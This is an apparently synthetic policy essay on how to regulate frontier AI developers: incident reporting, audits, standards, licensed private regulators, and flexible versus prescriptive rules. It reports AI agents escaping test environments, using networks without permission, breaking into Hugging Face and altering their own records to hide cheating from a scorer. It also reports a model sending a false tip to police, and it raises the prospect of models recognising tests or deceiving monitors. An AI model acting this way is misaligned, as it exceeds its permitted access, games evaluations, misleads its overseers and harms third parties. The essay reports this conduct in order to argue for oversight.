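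The break-in probably didn't count as a critical safety incident under California's definition. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but under the law a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage on that scale.

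The remaining category fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own records, but OpenAI could answer that hiding cheating from a scorer is far from catastrophic.

### Near misses under the FRONTIER Act

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require developers to report some near misses, though it has no separate reporting duty for them. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably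 believe such an incident had occurred.

If the deadline ran from the day OpenAI identified its agents, its report would have been due by 23 July, two days after it disclosed its role. The bill could have made a bigger difference in late May, when an internal team first saw agents using the internet without permission. If that was a loss of control, the government should have received a report about six weeks before the break-in. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a company could argue that agents that break a rule inside its own network are still under its control.

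The 72 hours also start only when the developer learns the facts. Anthropic had the transcript of its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days before anyone looked at it. Under such a rule, a company that never reads its logs has nothing to report. The law therefore has to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them, although it can let them choose how to look.

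Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask all frontier developers how often in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised boundary, for example by escaping a test environment or obtaining credentials, and how many of these events they disclosed. This yearly count would not depend on anyone's view of how serious each event was. But it would make the most careful companies look worst, because they find the most events. An auditor could correct for this by using the same method to search a random sample of each company's logs.

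### What auditors would be allowed to see

The FRONTIER Act would introduce two kinds of outside review.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Is the framework good enough? |
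| Frequency | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Reviewer | A competent third party | An organisation with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| First reader of the report | The developer, which then publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the department at the same time |

In both cases the developer would have to give timely access to the records, staff and systems that the reviewer reasonably needs. It could protect its secrets with security rules, and the bill expressly lets it restrict note-taking or require compliance auditors to read documents on its premises. A verification report would have to describe any material limit on what the reviewer could see. This is useful because a company could not quietly withhold the worst documents, and an official could ask about the gap. The compliance auditor's fee could not depend on the result. A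 developer that breaks these rules could have to pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

The compliance audit mostly checks facts, but independent verification relies much more on judgement because, under the bill, mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Company A could try to calculate this for its triage assistant by counting missed patients with and without it. But for a model that might help with a large cyberattack, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and an inspector would struggle to prove either wrong.

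The government also needs enough staff to read these documents. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the tasks of the new office in the Commerce Department. The office would have to write all the required regulations and set up the reporting channels within 180 days, license the verifiers, and receive every framework, transparency report, audit and assessment. If the office is too small, the reports will mainly be useful after an accident, when investigators want to know what the company had said.

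The bill may also replace the state laws. The July version would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a plan that would instead keep state laws that protect people better, but no revised bill text has followed.

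### California's auditors and the White House accord

California has begun by regulating the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

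Until 2029, then, a developer cannot rely on the registry to tell a serious auditor from a bad one. The recommendations Newsom released in November would make independent oversight compulsory. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praises them but notes that they leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Those two choices will probably affect the verifiers' independence more than any registry entry will.

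The White House has moved faster, though without legal force. In early December, six companies that had signed its AI accord in September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is what happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

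It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, but much harder to say what the auditor will do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the accord's pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for finishing the audits. The minimum standards are internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote itself. The accord still has some value, because a company with an auditor and written standards can be held to those standards later if Congress makes the audits compulsory.

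### How prescription returns

Companies that are free to choose their own method usually still want to know which one the inspector will accept. Someone then writes down the accepted method, and the rest of the industry copies it.

The EU's AI Act does this through harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Following a standard brings the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC then aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

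These standards are voluntary, but the presumption can give them nearly the same effect as a method prescribed by law. Suppose company A can follow a standard test procedure for €200,000 and be sure that the assessor will accept it. Its own procedure costs €100,000 and finds more of the dangerous errors, but there is a 30% chance that the assessor rejects it, which would delay the product and cost A €1 million. The expected cost of A's own procedure is €100,000 + 0.3 × €1,000,000 = €400,000. A will probably choose the standard procedure, even though its own would be better for patients.

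A standard can also settle questions that are not technical. Hadfield and Clark cite ISO/IEC 24027, a document on bias in AI systems, which offers statistical measures for a harm that courts otherwise assess through detailed legal analysis. The choice of measure can decide the result. In the earlier example, the triage assistant missed 5% of urgent patients who described their symptoms in a second language and about 0.6% of the others. Suppose second-language speakers account for 1,000 of the 10,000 daily consultations. If a standard told A to count missed patients as a share of all consultations in each group, the rates would be 0.1% and about 0.01%. An assessor who allowed a difference of one percentage point between groups would then pass the assistant, but would fail it if the rates were shares of urgent patients.

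Hadfield and Clark object to private committees making such choices. Most of the experts on these committees work for companies that will use the standards, and large companies can afford to send staff to meetings far more easily than small firms or consumer groups can. Hadfield and Clark call this a democratic deficit. Their objection is strong for discrimination and acceptable risk, but weaker for purely technical matters such as the format of a log, where most people have no reason to care which option the committee picks.

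Auditors' checklists can have the same effect without any official standard. An auditor who approves an unusual method has to defend that judgement if something goes wrong, so it is safer to follow the usual list. The FRONTIER Act would encourage this caution by requiring developers to incorporate widely accepted approaches and best practices into their frameworks, and compliance auditors to follow generally accepted auditing approaches. In an industry with so few large developers, "widely accepted" may soon mean whatever the biggest of them do. Suggestions in the EU's Code of Practice could similarly become de facto requirements, since a company that spends the suggested 20 business days on an evaluation has less to explain than one that spends ten.

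Governments sometimes want to write the checklist themselves. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 called for a state commission to publish standards, procedures and criteria for AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. A developer facing a different checklist in every state would have good reason to build its product around the strictest one.

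A small company without a safety team may prefer a list of required tests to an open-ended duty, and hospitals can compare two products more easily if both makers ran the same test. But a list causes problems when it is out of date or when a company does only what is on it. A standard is less likely to restrict engineering if it specifies the evidence required, such as how many urgent cases to test and what counts as a miss, and leaves the assistant's design to the company. It should also include a way for a company to show that a different test is at least as good.

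The FRONTIER Act has one sensible protection against outdated lists. Organisations applying for a licence would propose their own methods and explain how they would keep them up to date. The department's rules would have to provide for revoking a licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark go further than licensed auditors and propose what they call a regulatory market. The government sets the required result, for example a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators develop ways of achieving it, and the government licenses the regulators that can show their approach works. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and may switch.

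A private regulator could write rules, monitor its clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. It could also build technology that a public agency would be unlikely to develop. For triage software, it might collect the logs of every product it oversees and train a model to identify hospitals where the number of missed patients is rising. Companies would favour cheap, efficient regulators, which is supposed to encourage regulators to invest in better tools. Methods of checking could then change as quickly as the products. When the paper appeared, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark with Anthropic, both companies that such a market would regulate.

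Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk that a developer may choose the most lenient regulator, and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. In their model, private regulators cannot legally compete on leniency because each must achieve the result the government requires. The government would measure the results and suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that lower their standards to win clients. Competitors would also have a reason to expose them.

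This defence works only where the government can count the results, as it can with missed patients but not with catastrophes that haven't happened yet. The FRONTIER Act's rules would likewise provide for revoking a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But for the most serious risks, the government might discover that a model was unsafe only after the harm.

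Competing private regulators also need enough companies to regulate. If three regulators shared the accord's six signatories equally, each would find it hard to be strict, because losing one of its two clients would cost it half its income. Hadfield and Clark concede that competing regulators would be hard to sustain in a market with only two or three developers. They also expect the government's work to become easier because it could supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies, but it could supervise six developers directly. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for the many companies that build products like the triage assistant than for the few that train the most capable models.

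For those few, a public body could choose the verifier and pay it from a levy on developers, which would remove most of the incentive to be lenient. It could also test the verifiers. With one developer's cooperation, it might plant ten omissions in a risk file and count how many each verifier finds. This would help show which verifiers deserve more trust without waiting for an accident. The test would be hard to keep secret in such a small industry, so the public body would have to change the omissions each time.

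## The argument for leaving engineering to developers, premise by premise

A law that checks developers without prescribing their methods relies on them to choose good methods. The argument for relying on them has five premises.

1. AI methods change faster than governments can rewrite rules.
2. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do.
3. AI systems and their uses differ too much for one method to suit them all.
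4. Regulators can check results or, failing that, a firm's management.
5. Firms that have to answer for results will choose adequate methods.

If all five premises are true, the law should set duties and leave the engineering to developers. The fullest defence of this view is *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist. They compare a prescriptive rule to a guardrail, which is useful only if the builder knows where the road goes, and a management duty to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore as long as somebody holds the other end. They argue for the first three premises with few reservations. They doubt that regulators can measure the results of general-purpose models, so they rely on checking firms' management instead, and they expect firms to do better than regulators only if the firms have the right incentives.

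### AI methods change faster than rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model towards the answers people rate highly. Most recent work on making models refuse harmful requests had used this technique, but newer research already suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. If the rule had become law that year, it could have tied developers to the weaker method.

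One answer is to put such details in agency rules, which are usually easier to change than a statute, though this helps only if the agency has enough staff to keep them current. Leaving the details to voluntary standards may be no faster, since the committees that write them often need consensus, and the EU's standards for high-risk AI are already late.

American air pollution law is a more awkward case for the premise, because its technology-based approach was meant to be faster. According to *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated only a few toxic air pollutants in the 20 years after 1970. It had to base its limits on the danger to health, which invited long disputes. In 1990 Congress told it to base them on what available technology could achieve. Many of the resulting standards were emission limits, so factories kept some choice of equipment. The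 results were uneven, with oil refineries, drug makers and wood furniture makers achieving little or no additional reduction in emissions over the compliance period.

Copying good existing practice can be quicker than agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. Governments might argue for years about what probability of an AI-assisted cyberattack is tolerable, but they could write a rule on encrypting stored weights fairly quickly. The premise is convincing for training techniques but much less so for the ordinary precautions around a model.

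Fast change in AI also weakens flexible laws that rely on risk analysis instead of engineering rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that it makes audits before release difficult because what is being audited keeps changing. An auditor who approves a company's risk plan in March may know little about the model the company sells in September, so a flexible law needs frequent inspections.

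### Developers know more than regulators

The developers' advantage is clearest in testing. To find out what a model can do, testers have to try different prompts, tools and further training, and the best combination differs between models. Schuett and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff know which techniques work on their model. A fixed government test would probably underestimate the model's abilities. They also argue that judging a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, so a regulator could competently reject a bad plan before it was able to write good rules itself.

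Developers know less about what happens after they release a model. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that new uses often surprise developers, and that users, not the companies, discovered notable flaws in language models. They infer that regulators would do no better at predicting uses. That is probably right, but it also means developers' superior knowledge is mostly about how they built the model. Emergency doctors, for example, know more than company A or company B about how a heart attack can look like indigestion.

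The premise may even be false for the theft of model weights. National security agencies have experience with foreign spies that many AI companies lack, some of it classified, and Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to be able to use it.

However, a regulator that knows more than the industry can still write bad rules. American nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry because the US military had developed nuclear technology. They wrote detailed requirements for power plants, but the rules were burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards broader principles. This history supports leaving some engineering to companies even where the government has better experts.

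### No single method suits every system

AI systems differ in their design, training, uses and potential harms. Coglianese and Crum describe a model that takes restaurant orders. It seems harmless at first, but the same model no longer seems so once a customer asks it about a life-threatening allergy.

A uniform rule can also hide the problem it is meant to solve. If a law forbids developers to use any data on race, a model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the developer may find the discrimination harder to detect. Similarly, if a law had forbidden company A to record a patient's first language, A could not have discovered that the triage assistant missed 5% of urgent patients who described their symptoms in a second language.

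But systems with very different uses can share a risk. Valuable weights kept on a server can be stolen, whether the model sorts patients or writes advertisements. Coglianese and Crum accept that a law can prescribe a response to a well-specified risk. For example, it could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks for instructions on self-harm. They would also expect car brakes that use AI to pass the same test as any other brakes.

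The US National Academies observe in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that regulators in other industries tend to combine management requirements with rules aimed at specific sources of risk. The variety of AI systems is a good reason not to build a whole law out of engineering rules, but the law could still include a few.

### Regulators can check results or management

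Coglianese and Crum recommend performance standards mainly for narrow tasks with measurable results. They consider such standards for general-purpose models nearly as impractical as prescriptive rules, because a regulator would have to foresee every problem and find a way to measure it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness or clinical trial endpoints.

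The remaining option is management-based rules, and the evidence that they work comes mostly from other industries. In the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws that required factories using toxic chemicals to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the laws reduced the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released by more than the other plants did, and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source.

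This is encouraging, because the study is large and the states let the factories choose both their goals and their methods. But the study compared them with plants that had no planning duty, so it shows only that such a duty can be better than none. It doesn't show that the duty works better than requiring particular equipment.

The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A factory that expects a check may start reporting honestly and so appear to pollute more than before. AI incident reports will have the same problem.

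Evidence of this kind will be much harder to get for catastrophes. Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (2017), a summary of the National Academies' findings, notes that it is hard to assess rules meant mainly to prevent failures that are already rare. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of 30 years without one would be 74%. At 2% a year, it would still be 55%. A long quiet period would therefore be weak evidence about which law was better.

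Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions" of risk analysis. Outside reviewers can help. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That is plausible, but the need for such testing is easier to see after the accident.

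#### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Measured results can mislead as well. An American performance standard limited nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory using a published driving pattern. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test and turned the emission controls fully on, though they did much less on the road.

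In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different manufacturer, generally met the standard, so the limit was achievable. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing the software in about 482,000 American cars. The company soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

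Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of how companies game specific rules. It is also a warning about performance standards, since the law specified the test but left the engineering to Volkswagen. The company could cheat because the test was predictable. Regulators of AI should therefore vary their tests and measure systems in ordinary use. Their problem may be harder, because a model might learn to recognise a test without any engineer intending it.

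### Firms that answer for results will choose adequate methods

This is the weakest premise. Schuett and colleagues, who also want to begin with flexible rules, assume that it does not hold without close oversight, because competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety. They admit that bad incentives can be an argument for either flexible or exact rules, since a company that does not care about safety may choose poor methods if it is free to choose and may look for loopholes if the rules are exact.

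#### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 came close to applying this premise in full. It replaced detailed local rules with a national code that specified the results buildings had to achieve. For example, roofs and outer walls had to keep out water that could cause damage or undue dampness. Builders could follow an approved solution or persuade the local council, or a private certifier, that another design would work.

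Many houses built in the following years had plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame, little or no roof overhang, and frames of untreated timber. Water entered through small cracks and could not drain away, so the frames rotted behind walls that often looked sound for years. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected (range 22,000 to 89,000) and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home.

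The performance code was only part of the cause. A revised timber standard had permitted the untreated frames, so builders who followed written technical guidance could also build houses that rotted. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the crisis, blamed it largely on weak accountability. A new Building Act in 2004 strengthened the licensing of builders and the supervision of the bodies that approve their work. Later technical guidance also specified treated frames and, on higher-risk walls, a drained gap behind the cladding.

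The comparison with AI is uncomfortable because an authority had to approve new building methods with little experience of them, and the damage stayed hidden until thousands of buildings shared the same fault. By then many of the companies responsible had closed, so owners often sued the councils, which were still there to pay.

#### Harm that a company cannot pay for

The closed building companies illustrate a general weakness of liability, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company cannot lose more than it has, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent damage above that amount.

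Suppose company B is worth €10 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses its model for an attack that causes €200 billion of damage. The expected damage is €200 million a year. B can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is €10 million a year. A safeguard that costs €50 million a year would halve the risk.

| | Society | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | €200 million | €10 million |
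| Expected yearly loss with the safeguard | €100 million | €5 million |
| Yearly benefit of the safeguard | €100 million | €5 million |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | €50 million | €50 million |

The safeguard's value to society is twice its cost, but B would lose €45 million a year by paying for it. B could leave it out without being reckless or misinformed, so making B answer for the result is not enough to ensure that the safeguard is included.

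Compulsory insurance would help with moderate damage, because an insurer would charge B more for a dangerous model. But insurers would probably refuse to cover €200 billion, and they can go bankrupt too.

A better reply is to fine companies for a missing safeguard before anyone has been hurt. If B has yearly sales of €5 billion, a fine of 3% of sales is €150 million, and B would save money by installing the safeguard if its chance of being caught without it were above 30%. This is a strong argument that management duties backed by inspections and fines are better suited to catastrophic risk than liability alone.

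The fine works only if the inspector can prove that B should have had the safeguard. Under a general duty to manage risk, B's lawyers could argue that another measure was just as good, so a rule that names the safeguard is easier to enforce. The judgment-proof problem therefore supports some engineering rules, wherever experts agree on what works.

Volkswagen could pay for the harm it caused. Its emissions scandal cost it more than €30 billion, and it survived. But it apparently did not expect to be caught, so bigger penalties would not have helped much without better measurements.

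### Harm that nobody can undo

A recall is useful if somebody notices a fault before it has done most of its harm. When company A's release 3.2 misses too many urgent patients, going back to release 3.1 protects everyone who arrives afterwards. But if B's model helps a terrorist make a contagious pathogen, the disease would keep spreading even if B switched the model off a minute after learning of the outbreak. Similarly, once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. And if a system deceives its monitors, people might not notice the harm at all.

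The objection also affects learning from accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that aviation accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each one. A plane crash is terrible for the victims, but investigators can find the cause and correct it in other planes. No government could accept a pandemic as a way to learn how to improve the next model.

Whether it is worth delaying a system for more testing depends heavily on whether people can undo the damage it might cause. Suppose a six-month delay costs €5 billion in lost benefits and lets testers find and correct half of the faults that could cause a €10 trillion catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. If a recall could prevent 99% of the damage, the probability would have to exceed 1 in 10. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, but a company that plans to rely on recall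 should at least be able to explain which harm the recall would prevent.

Defenders of flexible rules can reasonably answer that this objection supports checks before release, not engineering rules. Such checks could include outside tests, gradual access and a duty to prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. Requiring a training method that reliably prevents the catastrophe will not help if nobody knows of one. An official could refuse permission to release a model without telling the developer how to build a safer one.

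Near misses can also supply some of the missing experience. Developers learned about agents that escape from tests from the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not cause a catastrophe. But some dangers may not be preceded by a smaller incident, and correcting the visible faults could make people too confident about the others. If the damage can't be repaired, a stop procedure and a good record of past versions are useful alongside approval before release, but they are poor substitutes for it.

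### AI safety management systems

A May 2026 proposal, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026), gives much more weight to what happens after release. It responded to reports that the Trump administration might bring back testing before release. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes an "AI Safety Management System", a framework for continuously evaluating systems in real use.

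It has three principles. First, independent assessors should keep examining what systems do in practice, with tests and certification before release as a baseline. Second, regulation should target demonstrable harm and avoid burdens that favour large companies over startups and open-source developers. Third, duties should grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and quickly correct faults should receive legal protection.

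Stoica is right that certification cannot cover everything, because an assessor cannot test how an agent will use a tool that does not exist yet. Continuous assessment would also have suited the triage assistant, whose miss rate changed with a small edit to its instructions.

The comparison with crime is less convincing. Governments restrict some dangerous abilities in advance, for example by controlling who may buy explosives, and Stoica accepts basic qualifications for drivers and doctors. A model can also run as thousands of copies at once, all with the same fault. Stoica wants regulation only to prohibit AI from doing what is illegal for a human. This is hard to reconcile with continuous assessment, because a developer could refuse assessment without harming anyone.

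The name comes from aviation, which kept its design requirements when it adopted safety management. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) dates the change to the late 1990s through the 2010s. Regulators had realised that sound designs did not prevent accidents in which people, procedures and technology interacted badly. The International Civil Aviation Organization published its first safety management manual in 2006, and its international standard became applicable in 2013. Aviation now combines fixed requirements with estimates of probability. An AI version would need an equally serious baseline before release, and Stoica does not say how demanding that baseline should be.

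Legal protection for companies that report incidents is the most useful part of the proposal. *Beyond Training* cites the researcher Chatzipanagiotis, who similarly recommends that the EU separate incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators. The protection should cover reporting an incident but not the damage the incident caused. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by promptly reporting harm it should have prevented, which would make the judgment-proof problem worse.

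Stoica also has a commercial interest. Arena, one of the companies Stoica co-founded, ranks AI models and could gain customers from a law requiring continuous evaluation. A regulator should therefore decide who counts as an independent assessor, but Stoica's interest is no reason to reject continuous evaluation.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues take a middle position. They would begin with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and have regulators and outside experts closely supervise how developers apply them. Governments would urgently hire people who can judge the developers' work. As good practice emerged, more specific rules would gradually replace the principles.

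The argument has seven premises. The risks are poorly understood and changing, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve those practices. Developers' interests differ from the public's. Regulators lack knowledge and access, but they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

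They decide how specific a rule should be by asking whether people understand the risk, whether a particular action is known to reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how far the companies' interests match the law's purpose. They then apply these questions to nine practices from a British government paper. The table shows their 2024 assessment alongside a judgement of what a rule could reasonably require in late 2026.

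| Practice | Suitable detail in 2024 | Ready for a specific rule in late 2026 | Still too uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy with capability thresholds | Low | Publish it, follow it and record every change | The thresholds |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Low | Access for outside testers and enough time | The test methods |
| Reports to government | High | Content and deadlines | The exact definition of a near miss |
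| Security, including weights | Medium | Basic access controls, encryption and logs | Defence against the most capable states |
| Channels for reporting flaws | High for ordinary software, lower for AI | A contact point and protection for honest researchers | When to publish a bypass |
| Marking AI-generated material | Fairly high, lower for agents | A duty to mark it | One compulsory watermark |
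| Research on risks | Low | Some access for outside researchers | The research agenda |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Low | Monitoring of agents and a tested stop | The design of the monitor |
| Checks on training data | Low | Records of where the data came from | A compulsory filter |

Protecting model weights from theft is the best candidate for a prescriptive rule, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy, the precautions hardly depend on how the model works, and governments have relevant expertise. By 2024 experts had written fairly prescriptive guidance. A law could require developers of the most capable models to encrypt stored weights, let only a few people copy them, have two people approve each transfer, and log every access. It should not name an encryption program, because the program could become outdated.

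Agent monitoring has matured quickly because of the incidents in 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it is reasonable to require that every powerful agent that can reach a network have live monitoring, records it cannot change, and a named person on duty who can pause it. These requirements should also apply to internal tests.

Reading the agent's chain of thought is useful today, but a law should not require the monitor to do it, because models increasingly reason without showing it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is promising, but one company's recent rule is weak evidence for a legal time limit. Lawmakers could instead require each developer to set its own limit and practise meeting it.

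Other practices are not ready, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and methods of testing for them. Requiring one method now would give companies certainty without much assurance that the models were safe.

Schuett and colleagues expect rules to become more specific over time, but note that requirements can also become broader. Nuclear and aviation regulation both added broader duties after detailed requirements had proved insufficient. Giving each engineering rule an expiry date would be a sensible precaution. If a rule on weights lapsed after three years unless renewed, the regulator would have to check whether it still worked.

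#### Small companies and exact rules

The middle position is meant for the few companies that develop the most capable models. They can pay lawyers and safety teams to work out what "acceptable" means, while a small company often prefers to be told. If a full risk analysis costs €300,000, a company with yearly sales of €2 million spends 15% of its sales on it, and a company with sales of €5 billion spends 0.006%. The small company may also have nobody who can judge whether its analysis is good enough.

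Freedom to choose a method can therefore favour large companies, although its supporters often present it as protection for startups. The best answer is probably to offer small companies an exact but optional procedure that counts as compliance, much as the EU's harmonised standards are meant to do. Company A would then know what evidence to have ready before the inspector arrived.
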